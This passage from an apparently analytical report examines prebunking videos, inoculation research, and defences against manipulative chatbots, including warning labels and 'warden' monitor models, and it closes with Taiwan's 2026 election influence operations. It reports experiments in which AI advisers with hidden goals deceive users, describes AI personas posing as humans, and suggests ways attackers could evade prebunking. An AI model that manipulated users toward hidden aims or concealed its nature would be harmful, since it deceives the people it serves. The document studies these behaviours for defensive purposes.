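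The University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* compares the 5-point gain with ordinary YouTube advertising, which typically raises brand awareness by no more than 1% in surveys of under 45,000 people. The videos did well by that standard, even though many people were waiting to skip them.

### Ukrainian refugees in Central Europe

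In autumn 2022 Jigsaw used the method in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, where millions of people were seeing hostile stories about Ukrainian refugees. After talking to local fact-checkers, charities and officials, it chose two narratives that were beginning to spread. One blamed refugees for the rising cost of living, and the other portrayed them as violent. Jigsaw ran a video about each narrative in each country. The videos combined both kinds of prebunking by using stories that viewers were likely to encounter to teach them to recognise scapegoating and fearmongering.

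Google's prebunking videos had 38 million views across Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, according to *Google's now will be 'prebunking' online misinformation* (Klepper, 2023). Cybersecurity Help's *Google's prebunking study shows a rise in users capable of spotting disinformation* reports that they reached 80% of Facebook users in Czechia, 69% in Slovakia and 62% in Poland, and that the share of viewers who could correctly identify false claims rose by 8%.

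That figure does not show the large differences between countries. The effect was greatest in Poland, while in Slovakia the videos had "little to no discernible effect", Klepper reports. One possible reason is that Jigsaw dubbed the videos into Slovak instead of making them for a Slovak audience. If so, a small country cannot assume that a translation of somebody else's campaign will work. The survey result also does not show whether fewer Poles blamed refugees for high prices.

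### The European Union campaign and a Lithuanian test

Google, Jigsaw and Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, ran a larger campaign around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Three animated videos followed a detective who spotted scapegoating, attempts to discredit someone with misleading statements, and information taken out of context. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* says the paid advertisements, aimed mainly at people aged 45 and over, reached more than 120 million people in five countries.

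The campaign probably reached far fewer than 120 million different people. Moonshot's figures for each country add up to about that number only if someone who saw all three videos counts three times. Each video reached about 10 million people in France and 13 million in Germany, for example, and the three audiences within each country were probably mostly the same people. The true total could be nearer 40 million, which would still be very large.

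YouTube asked 304,565 people one question. Those who had seen a video were asked within 48 hours of watching it, and they were 1.53% more likely than the control groups to identify the technique. Moonshot multiplied the gains by audience size to estimate that more than 1.5 million people had improved. The estimate counts a person twice if two videos helped them.

Results from other campaigns vary widely. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* reports average gains of 8.7% in Ukraine, 5.4% in Germany in 2023 and 1.8% in Indonesia. A defender planning a campaign should therefore not assume it will match the 5-point gain from the first YouTube study.

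Moonshot also tested the European videos on more than 19,000 people aged 45 and over in 12 countries, including Lithuania. Participants watched one of the videos or an unrelated one, then judged both manipulative and ordinary headlines. At least one video improved participants' judgements in every country, and viewers across the whole sample got better at telling the two kinds of headline apart. Moonshot divided the laboratory gains by six to allow for people paying less attention outside a study, and got 1.61%, close to the result on YouTube. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because it depends on the choice of six.

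This is some evidence from a Baltic country, but Lithuanians may have less to gain than Western Europeans. The scapegoating video improved discernment by 4.3% in Western Europe but by only 0.1% in Eastern Europe, where people were already better at spotting scapegoating. Less educated viewers of that video, who probably needed the most help, improved by 0.6%, compared with 3.7% for highly educated viewers.

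Moonshot produced the videos in all 24 official EU languages and in Russian. The Russian versions would have suited Estonia and Latvia, where local fact-checkers struggle to reach Russian speakers, but neither country was among the five with paid advertisements.

### Nineteen seconds on Instagram

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain, but from a weaker design. In early 2025, the team showed 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation. It used a fake headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer" as an example. Between one and ten days later, users saw another headline and chose whether it was an example of fearmongering or a false dilemma. In the video group, 60% of the 403 people who answered chose correctly, compared with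 38% of 403 people in a control group.

Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers kept people born in April, July and October out of the video group. Birth month would have been a reasonable substitute for random assignment if they had tested everyone else, but they tested only the 12% of users who had watched at least half the video, and fewer than 1% of those answered. The control group was not selected for interest in this way.

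People could also answer the quiz correctly without having become harder to fool. Someone who vaguely remembered a video about frightening headlines, for example, could choose "fearmongering". The control group's 38% was below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that many people did not know what the terms meant.

If the 12% who watched half of the advertisement improved by 21 points and the rest learned nothing, the average gain among everyone who received it was about 2.5 points (0.12 × 21), which is much closer to the results elsewhere. Persuading people to watch may therefore matter as much as improving the lesson.

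### What an extra correct answer costs

On YouTube, a view of at least 30 seconds cost about $0.05 and raised the chance of a correct answer by about 5 percentage points, so each additional correct answer cost about $1. If a view cost the same in the EU campaign, where the gain was 1.53 percentage points, each additional correct answer would have cost about $3.30.

The Instagram advertisement cost $8.25 per thousand showings, or about $7,300 for roughly 889,000 showings. That is 16 cents for each of the 45,285 people who watched at least half of the video. Dividing by the gain of 0.21 gives about 76 cents, assuming the video caused the whole difference between the groups. None of these prices includes the cost of making the videos.

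At the YouTube price, showing a video to 20 million Taiwanese adults would cost $1 million, and about a million more of them would answer one quiz question correctly the next day. That is about $1 per additional correct answer, far cheaper than the $48 to $74 that Chen and colleagues estimated for persuading one voter with a chatbot, but a quiz answer is also much easier to change than a vote.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

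Suppose someone reads ten true and ten false headlines before and after a course.

| | False headlines they reject | True headlines they reject |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| After a course that improves judgement | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| After a course that spreads suspicion | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Both courses raise the number of false headlines caught from six to eight, so an evaluator who tested only false headlines would rate them equally. Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War. An operator could report more enemy aircraft by reading the screen better or by calling every flicker a plane.

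In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford explains how the main dispute about prebunking came to be whether it helps people tell true news from false. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier inoculation experiments and concluded that the training had made people more sceptical without making them better at telling the two apart. Another team reached a similar conclusion the following year using its own data.

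Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to separate reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall.

Stafford finds the analysis impressive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the group's false headlines were unrealistically easy to recognise, for example, more experiments of the same kind would not correct the error. This matters because the researchers tend to use the clearest examples of each technique, which makes more sense for teaching than for testing.

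In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues report five experiments with 7,286 people. A video about emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it but no better at judging which headlines were true. Their judgement improved only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers' explanation is that people often overlook accuracy when they read social media.

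The two sets of results can both be right. Spotting a technique helps people spot false posts only if false posts use it more often than true ones do. If 60% of false posts and 20% of true ones use frightening language, distrusting every frightening post is useful, though it means rejecting a fifth of the true posts. If frightening language is equally common in both, the same rule doesn't help, however well readers apply it. The results of an experiment therefore depend heavily on which headlines the researchers choose.

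People also have to notice the technique without being asked about it. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, put real misinformation into a simulated feed for 2,430 British participants and found that inoculation reduced engagement with it. But Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) studied emotional manipulation in a feed and concluded that inoculation had *Limited effectiveness*, as they put it in their title.

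There is good evidence that the videos teach people to recognise a manipulation technique, but weaker evidence that they improve judgement. Adding a reminder about accuracy takes a few more seconds and gives a campaign a better chance of doing both.

### Decay and booster videos

A prebunking lesson watched a month before an election is of little use if its effect fades within a week. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) studied how long such effects last in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, using five experiments that followed 11,759 people over time. They found that reminders to refresh people's memory of the lesson extended its effect.

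Van der Linden and colleagues, who cite this work, say that how well people remember a lesson is one of the best predictors of how long its protection lasts. They add that a short lesson on one technique tends to last longer than a broad lesson on several, because there is less to remember. A campaign therefore has to choose between brief protection against many techniques and longer protection against one.

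Their own Instagram study appears to show no decay after five months, when 66% of respondents in the video group and 44% in the control group chose the right answer, a gap of 22 points. But the second poll probably reached different people from the first, and only 244 of the video viewers answered. If the most interested viewers were also the most willing to answer the second poll, it would miss much of the forgetting.

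In Germany, France and Italy, the EU campaign also ran 20-second versions of its videos, which could serve as reminders. YouTube can show these as advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Viewers learned less from them than from the 50-second versions, but their recognition still improved. Running the long version a month before a vote and the short one in the last week would fit what researchers know about memory, although it would roughly double the number of views to pay for.

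### Taiwan's advance warnings

Taiwan's government has mostly warned people about particular dangers instead of giving general lessons. Its warning in February 2020 that Chinese internet users might alter official documents was a prebunk, since it described a trick people could look out for. Audrey Tang has also described making a video in 2022, well before the presidential election of January 2024, to show how easily someone with a laptop could deepfake Tang.

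It is unclear from the election whether the deepfake warning worked. Deepfakes had less impact that year than the cruder fakes Yu describes, but that may be because of the warning or because attackers found simpler methods good enough. A warning about deepfakes can also do harm if it leads voters to dismiss a genuine recording of a politician. To measure both effects, a researcher would have to show people real videos as well as fake ones.

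Claims of vote fraud are a better target because officials can predict them and the facts are available in advance. Taiwanese polling staff count paper ballots by hand in front of the public, holding up each one and reading out the vote. A voter who knows this before election day has an answer to a rumour about rigged counting machines and can go and watch the count.

Fraud claims nevertheless spread after the 2024 vote, some with video clips of supposed miscounting. Open counting lets fact-checkers compare such clips with other recordings, but it also gives attackers more footage to take out of context. Research elsewhere offers modest support for prebunking. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) cites a study in which a prebunking message protected voters against distrust of delayed election results.

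The success of prebunking may depend as much on who delivers it as on what it says. *When Truth Misleads* warns that people who already distrust an authority may dismiss its inoculation or react against it. The Taiwanese voters most likely to believe that the government rigs elections are also the least likely to accept its explanation of why it can't rig them. In Moonshot's survey, Europeans trusted experts, academics and independent content creators more than politicians to deliver prebunking, which suggests using election observers or popular video makers from rival parties.

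### Lessons against AI-written lies

Prebunking doesn't have to wait for software to match a rumour to a stored reply, so it avoids the serious problem that rewording causes for Cofacts. A viewer who has learned to distrust posts that demand instant action can apply that lesson to any of a thousand versions of the port rumour. The lesson also works in family LINE groups and private conversations, which fact-checkers can't reach.

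In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the method on false claims written by AI. They first used a language model to find the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of the claims. Distorted information was more common than invented information.

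They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. The group with the full briefing read about 13 kinds of strategy, practised spotting them, and learned that a persuasive style does not prove a claim false. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how believable they found seven true claims and 13 false ones by GPT-4o. The average gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

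The briefing helped more when people knew little about the topic, with a gain of 0.42 points on unfamiliar claims and almost none on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same, so the briefing did not spread general suspicion. These results are encouraging for the first hours of a crisis, when nobody has checked a rumour yet. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing. Fewer people also finished the longer briefings (85% against 92%), so those who remained may have been more motivated. Nobody tested whether the gain lasted.

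The same briefing had a much larger effect on the language model GPT-4o-mini. When the model judged the claims in the role of various Americans, the briefing widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.77 to 2.06 points. A tool like this could help volunteers decide which new messages to examine first, but it would need the reminder that persuasive style is not proof. Without that reminder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became more suspicious of true claims and no better at rejecting false ones.

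Attackers can also learn from prebunking lessons. When Guo and colleagues gave a language model the same playbook and asked it to write false claims, AI judges found the claims slightly more believable. Briefing the judges lowered believability by more than the playbook had raised it, but the researchers did not test this on people.

A simpler way round prebunking is to avoid the tricks it teaches people to spot. The YouTube and Instagram quizzes used capital letters, terrifying diseases and absurd choices. An attacker can tell a model to leave these out and write a calm, false report that arrivals at Keelung fell by 40% this week and two shipping lines changed their schedules. If calm lies become common, frightening language will no longer help people tell false posts from true ones. People who still rely on it may distrust real warnings that are frightening and urgent, such as an air-raid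 alert.

Persuasive chatbots are an even poorer match for these lessons, because they work largely by making many plausible factual claims. The closest lesson in the European campaign covered information taken out of context, but a sentence doesn't show what context is missing. To notice that a chatbot has left out the five shipping lines that kept to their schedules, a person has to know about them already or look them up. Prebunking also did not significantly reduce how often people followed a manipulative chatbot's recommendations in a small trial reported in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026).

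Lessons about who is speaking may stay useful for longer than lessons about style. In Moonshot's Ukrainian campaign, the most effective video explained astroturfing, the practice of making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Its viewers improved by 17.8%, about twice the campaign's average. An AI persona can easily avoid stylistic signs such as capital letters, but an operation that depends on a hundred invented dockers still has to pretend they exist. Viewers who know about astroturfing would still struggle to tell which dockers are real, but they might wait for a second source before acting on a claim, for example by queuing for petrol.

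## Warnings and AI helpers against persuasive chatbots

People may watch a prebunking video weeks before a chatbot tries to persuade them, and many will have forgotten it by then. Researchers have recently tested short warnings shown seconds before the conversation, and software that reads the conversation as it happens and alerts the user. In most of the experiments, these defences made chatbots less persuasive. Other researchers have used persuasive chatbots as a defence, to argue people out of conspiracy theories.

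### A four-sentence warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that takes a few seconds to read. It says that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives other than informing people. It adds that someone can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The control group saw no warning.

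Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political issue, had at least three exchanges with a model that argued against their view, and then gave their opinion again. For people who started near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose the model's side at random. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed denser housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The measure of their opinion also included their choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5.

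The warning reduced the shift in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Opinions in the control groups moved 8.4 points out of 100 on average, so a 48% reduction would leave a shift of about 4.4 points. That figure is a rough estimate because the shift varied widely between issues. When the researchers combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by only 2.1 points.

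One group in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this made no significant difference. Defenders could therefore write a useful warning without knowing what an attacker wants. However, participants read the warning just before the chat and gave their opinions just after it, so the experiments do not show whether the protection lasts or whether people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly.

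Warnings may also work less well outside politics. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. An explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels did not seem to be enough to protect them. Shoppers see such labels every day and may have learned to ignore them.

### Does a warning make people discount the truth?

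A warning would do harm if it made people dismiss accurate information along with propaganda. Orchinik and Rand found that general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not a significant drop. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still discount a true statement from the chatbot they are using. The experiments did not compare accurate arguments with misleading ones, and the researchers call for tests of how warnings affect beneficial persuasion.

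The closest available test of warning people about a persuasive chatbot is in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. The researchers told 132 participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points among 333 participants who were not told. The difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to detect a modest reduction in the AI's effect, but the researchers calculated a probability of at least 97% that at least half of the effect remained.

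People may therefore discount one-sided political arguments more than solid evidence, which is what a defender would want. But the notice in this experiment disclosed only the AI's goal, while Orchinik and Rand's warning also covered possible bias and manipulation. A direct test would give people the same warning before they talked to either an honest or a deceptive chatbot.

### Labels that disclose a chatbot's purpose

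Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label giving this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults. Each participant chatted with a model that argued for one of 60 policies.

Opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of participants in all three groups knew they had talked to an AI. The third group also saw the chatbot's purpose and its actual instructions, including the order to hide that purpose, and their opinions moved only 6.3 points. They argued back more in their heads but did not leave the conversation sooner.

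Such a disclosure works only if the operator is honest. A health ministry that followed the rule might lose half its chatbot's effect. It could also damage its reputation, since participants who saw the disclosure favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. A foreign operator who ignored the rule would avoid both harms. A general warning avoids this problem because a school, an election commission or a messaging app can give it without the operator's cooperation.

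### A second model that watches the conversation

A warning shown before a chat can't alert someone when the chatbot starts to mislead them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) used a second language model, which they call a warden, to do this.

At each turn, the first AI sends the user a message. The warden then reads the conversation so far and either stays silent or sends the user a private note. The note rates the risk as medium or high, explains the problem in two or three sentences and suggests one action. The user then replies to the first AI. The warden can't block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning, and the user makes the final decision.

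The researchers tested this on 120 people who made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which plan to present to a board, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the four tasks, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. Half the design included a warden.

Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden used an older and weaker model than the adviser, so a defender may not need the best technology. The warden helped most in the investment task, where it cut the adviser's success rate by 45 percentage points. In the hiring task, the reduction was 19 points and could have been due to chance.

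The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the adviser had no hidden goal, users with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than users without one. In the hiring task, for example, the warden sometimes misclassified an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as manipulation.

This drawback matters more when hostile conversations are rare. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI for advice and ten of the AIs have a hidden goal. At the rates in this experiment, a warden would save three or four people from a bad decision and turn about 85 away from a good one. If both errors were equally serious, it would do more good than harm only if more than about a fifth of conversations were hostile. Some of its errors did little harm, because people who refused to share a whole folder usually offered the one file the assistant needed. Even so, a warden seems better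 suited to conversations that already carry some risk, such as those with strangers, than to every chat.

### Tests with simulated users

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations in which a language model played the user, covering 14 kinds of decision. Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. Honest advisers' success also fell by 14.8 percentage points with a warden. A warden only as capable as the simulated user protected it almost as well as one as capable as the adviser. Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 13.5% of the time against the weaker warden and 10.8% against the stronger one.

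In a smaller simulation, hostile advisers succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could only issue a risk alert, without explaining it, than when it could write a full note. This suggests that users need a reason to change course, but the finding may not hold for people. The simulated users followed the warden's advice far more closely than the human participants did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how many people a warden would protect.

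### Alerts on the screen

AI Watchdog, a system built by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, shows the helper on the screen as a cartoon dog. A separate model checks each exchange for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery, favouritism towards a brand and false claims to human experience. The dog sleeps when there is no conversation, watches during one, and barks when the model detects possible manipulation. The user then sees the suspected type and a question to think about.

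The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation, and the chatbot tried to manipulate them in ten of its 28 replies. One group had no helper, and two groups read about the tricks beforehand. The other two saw alerts during the chat. One of these groups could dismiss the alerts, while the other had to answer them in writing.

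| Help that participants received | How often they followed the manipulative advice |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
| Lesson beforehand, with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts they had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the group with dismissible alerts differed significantly from the group without help. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that was more expensive and lower-rated than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the alerts. The other alerts required a written answer, which may have annoyed people, but with 30 participants in each group, the difference between the two kinds of alert could be due to chance.

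Participants could also flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten. The dismissible alerts changed people's choices without making them more likely to flag manipulation. A test that measured only whether people could identify manipulation would have missed this benefit.

The warnings appeared too often. Based on the researchers' error counts, a typical user with dismissible alerts saw about 13, including about four after replies that the researchers had not designed to be manipulative. People might tolerate that for half an hour in a paid experiment but turn the alerts off at home.

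A more detailed interface reduced the chatbot's influence the most, but under conditions that a real defender would not have. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments. After its third reply, some participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic's name and the aim it served. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points among people without the interface, a reduction of 78%.

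The interface used the chatbot's own plan to highlight its tactics, and no attacker would share that plan. When the researchers had a separate model identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% is therefore closer to what a helper could achieve if it detected every tactic.

None of the three teams tested its helper on people facing a political campaign. The helpers mostly looked for flattery, guilt, false urgency and similar pressure, so they might miss a calm list of selected facts about Taiwan's ports. To catch it, a helper would have to check each claim while the user waited for the next message.

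### AI that argues against conspiracy theories

A chatbot that supplies many facts can also correct a false belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced this use of AI in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. The AI summarised the belief, and participants rated how likely it was to be true. The AI then argued against the reasons they had given, and participants rated the belief again. The reductions in belief were unusually large for a correction, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite the experiments as evidence that a chatbot's effects can last for weeks.

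In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it works. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
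| AI instructed to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The effect did not require a friendly tone, a long reply or a belief that the AI was neutral. The researchers suggest that humans might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence, which is difficult because nobody knows the details of every conspiracy theory.

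A second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, compared a full conversation with a single message written for the participant. The conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, the single message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4. Cofacts, whose chatbot sends everyone the same stored reply to a rumour, could instead ask users why they find the rumour believable and send one message that answers their reasons. Volunteers could not check every such message before it went out, though, so Cofacts would have to trust the AI more than it does now.

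Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. The average rating in the second experiment fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it. Someone who thinks the government is hiding the truth about the ports may also refuse to discuss it with a fact-checker's chatbot.

### New conspiracy theories and lasting effects

Information operations often exploit events that happened only hours or days earlier, when a model has little evidence to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking conversations soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

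The conversations lowered belief in participants' own theories by 7.0 points after the first attack and 7.5 after the second, compared with a chat about something else. Compared with a fact sheet, they lowered it by 5.6 and 6.5 points. When little was known about Trump's attacker, the AI relied less on evidence and more on advising caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. The earliest of these conversations was three days after the event, so the results do not cover the first hours of a rumour.

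The team also tested whether a single debunking conversation made people more resistant to later conspiracy theories, and the evidence was mixed. Two months after the first attack, police found another gunman on Trump's property. Participants who had already had a debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. But after the Kirk experiment, a follow-up with 872 people found no significant effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. The debunking group's general belief in conspiracies was still 3.3 points lower than the control groups'.

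### The same ability serves both sides

An attacker can use the same models to spread conspiracy theories. In their experiments on promoting such theories, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and that both effects spread to theories the participants had not discussed. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and in the experiment without safeguards it rose more among people whom the AI had misled. Someone who has been deceived by one chatbot could therefore be slightly more willing to listen to the next, whoever runs it.

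More persuasive models help both attackers and defenders, so defenders cannot count on better AI to give them an advantage. Honesty helps defenders somewhat, because they can publish their chatbot's instructions and let outsiders check its claims. But an attacker can approach thousands of people who never asked for a conversation, while a fact-checker usually waits for someone to ask.

Attackers can use warnings too. A propagandist could tell people that a fact-checker's chatbot was instructed to change their minds, which would often be true. If people discounted the fact-checker's evidence as much as they discounted political arguments in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the warning would protect the propagandist's lie from correction.

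### Personas that pretend to be human

A warning about chatbots helps only people who realise they may be talking to one. The target of a chatbot posing as a Keelung docker may never connect the warning with her new friend. Hiding the AI need not make it less persuasive, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which AI conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

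Defenders could instead warn people that any stranger who raises politics online might be an AI instructed to persuade them. None of these experiments tested this warning, and it could also make people suspicious of sincere strangers.

A helper could do better than a label here because it can examine a message without knowing who wrote it, but it has to see the conversation. A tool built for a website's chatbot would not automatically work in LINE, and the people most at risk would have to install it before they knew they needed it. If 5% of voters used a helper that halved persuasion, the average effect on the electorate would fall by only 2.5%. Early users would probably be people who were already wary, like those who forward messages to Cofacts.

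They would also have to let software read their private messages. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want helpers to be independent of the chatbot companies and to run on the user's device, which would keep the messages private, but their prototype sent conversations to a model that the researchers hosted. A government could pay for a better service, but many Taiwanese would not want a ministry's software reading their family chats, especially during an election.

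A messaging app could turn on a helper for everyone, so users wouldn't have to install one. But the company would then decide what counted as manipulation in millions of private conversations. An attacker might also release a free helper that flagged accurate reports and ignored propaganda. Participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in their helper at an average of 3.9 out of 5 after only a few conversations, so a hostile helper might also gain trust quickly.

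## Taiwan's November 2026 local elections

On 28 November 2026, Taiwan elected its mayors and county chiefs. For much of the year, accounts that appeared to be Chinese had attacked the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), often with AI videos. Fact-checkers, police, researchers, officials and platforms responded. Researchers usually test one defence at a time on paid participants, but in Taiwan several defences ran at once against a real opponent. The election therefore provides good evidence of what defenders noticed and how quickly they acted, but much weaker evidence of what voters believed.

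### The 2024 election and the GoLaxy papers

Before Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024, a network of fake accounts called Spamouflage or Dragonbridge posted videos of AI-generated news anchors. The anchors promoted *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, an e-book of allegations about the outgoing president. Jao quotes an analysis that found "practically no engagement from organic users".

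The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* judged that Chinese operations probably had minimal impact on the result. It credited Taiwan's resilient civil society and, in part, the government's warnings and its crackdown on fake polls. But the videos of AI anchors may simply have been dull, and if hardly anyone watched them, civil society had little to resist.

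Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing (part II)* reports that until mid-December 2023, AI disinformation was less common than conventionally edited video and audio. AI may have mattered more for running fake accounts than for faking video and audio. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence, found that AI helped fake accounts vary their posts and posting times, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026).

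Some operators reused identical wording. During the July and August 2025 votes on recalling opposition legislators, Doublethink Lab found 51 China-linked accounts posing as Taiwanese women on dating sites. NewsGuard reports that the accounts published the same anti-DPP slogan in 91 posts, which anyone could have found with a text search.

Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company also known as Zhongke Tianji, pointed to more sophisticated methods. Researchers at Vanderbilt University found that the company was exploring AI that could write large amounts of material for people with particular views. OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Personas to Interfere in Taiwan Elections* (2025) describes reports that GoLaxy's systems created personas to target influential people ahead of Taiwan's 2026 and 2028 elections. The papers are evidence of what the company wanted to build, but not of whether anyone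 used it on Taiwanese voters. The 2026 campaign was the first good opportunity to look for such use.

### Two and a half million messages

The largest figure of the campaign came from Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which told legislators in October that China had spread more than 2.5 million disputed or false items in the first nine months of 2026, or about 9,000 a day (Lee, 2026, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*). That was about 48% more than the 1.69 million of a year earlier. The items concerned energy, food security, defence and individual candidates.

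"Disputed" is a broad category that might include an angry but sincere post about electricity prices. Like the bureau's count of fake accounts in 2025, the figure measures activity, and part of the rise could come from better detection.

The broadcaster SET News reported in October that nearly 70% of the items were on Facebook, while the share on Threads, Meta's text-based network, had doubled. Threads nevertheless received most of the attention in November. 徐 (2026), in *台灣人超愛用Threads！華郵揭全球罕見現象 成中國資訊戰新目標*, summarises a Washington Post report that Threads' popularity in Taiwan, which is unusual by world standards, has made it a new target for Chinese operations. Defenders who concentrate on Threads could easily neglect Facebook, where most of the material is.

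### The accounts that Meta removed

Officials reported nearly 2,700 suspicious Threads accounts to Meta in the weeks before the vote, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. Almost all the accounts were less than four months old. A government report grouped 2,400 of them into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, a sign that someone created them in batches. About 74% gave China as their location, 25% gave none and 1% gave Russia.

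Meta removed the accounts and said its own systems had already disabled many of them. But it said that none of these "low-quality fake accounts" had posted about the election and that most had no followers.

Taiwanese officials described something much more threatening. One told Reuters that accounts often posed as ordinary people interested in subjects such as fortune-telling, then began attacking candidates, and finally said they were too disappointed to vote. A few days earlier, SET News had reported that security agencies had found more than 2,000 Chinese and Russian accounts on Threads that had switched from posting about group shopping, sport or fortune-telling to writing long political posts. Some posed as DPP supporters, and some used tarot readings to make political predictions.

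Both descriptions could be accurate if the officials were talking about the wider campaign and Meta only about the accounts on the list. They may also define an election post differently. For example, one might count a complaint about the government that doesn't name a candidate, while the other might not. If neither explanation holds, one of them is wrong. Meta has a reason to make the problem look small, and the government to make it look large. Independent researchers could settle this with the list of accounts and copies of their posts.

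An attacker can still use an account without followers to like and repost other accounts' material, or keep it idle until the last days of the campaign. Removing 2,700 such accounts might therefore have prevented a lot of amplification or none.

Other figures in the same Reuters investigation are harder to dismiss. Taiwan told Meta that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI videos, mostly attacking DPP politicians and policies. The videos attracted 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions, or about 1,100 each. Some of those interactions could have come from other fake accounts, but the videos clearly had a larger audience than the 2024 news anchors.

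### Deepfakes as entertainment

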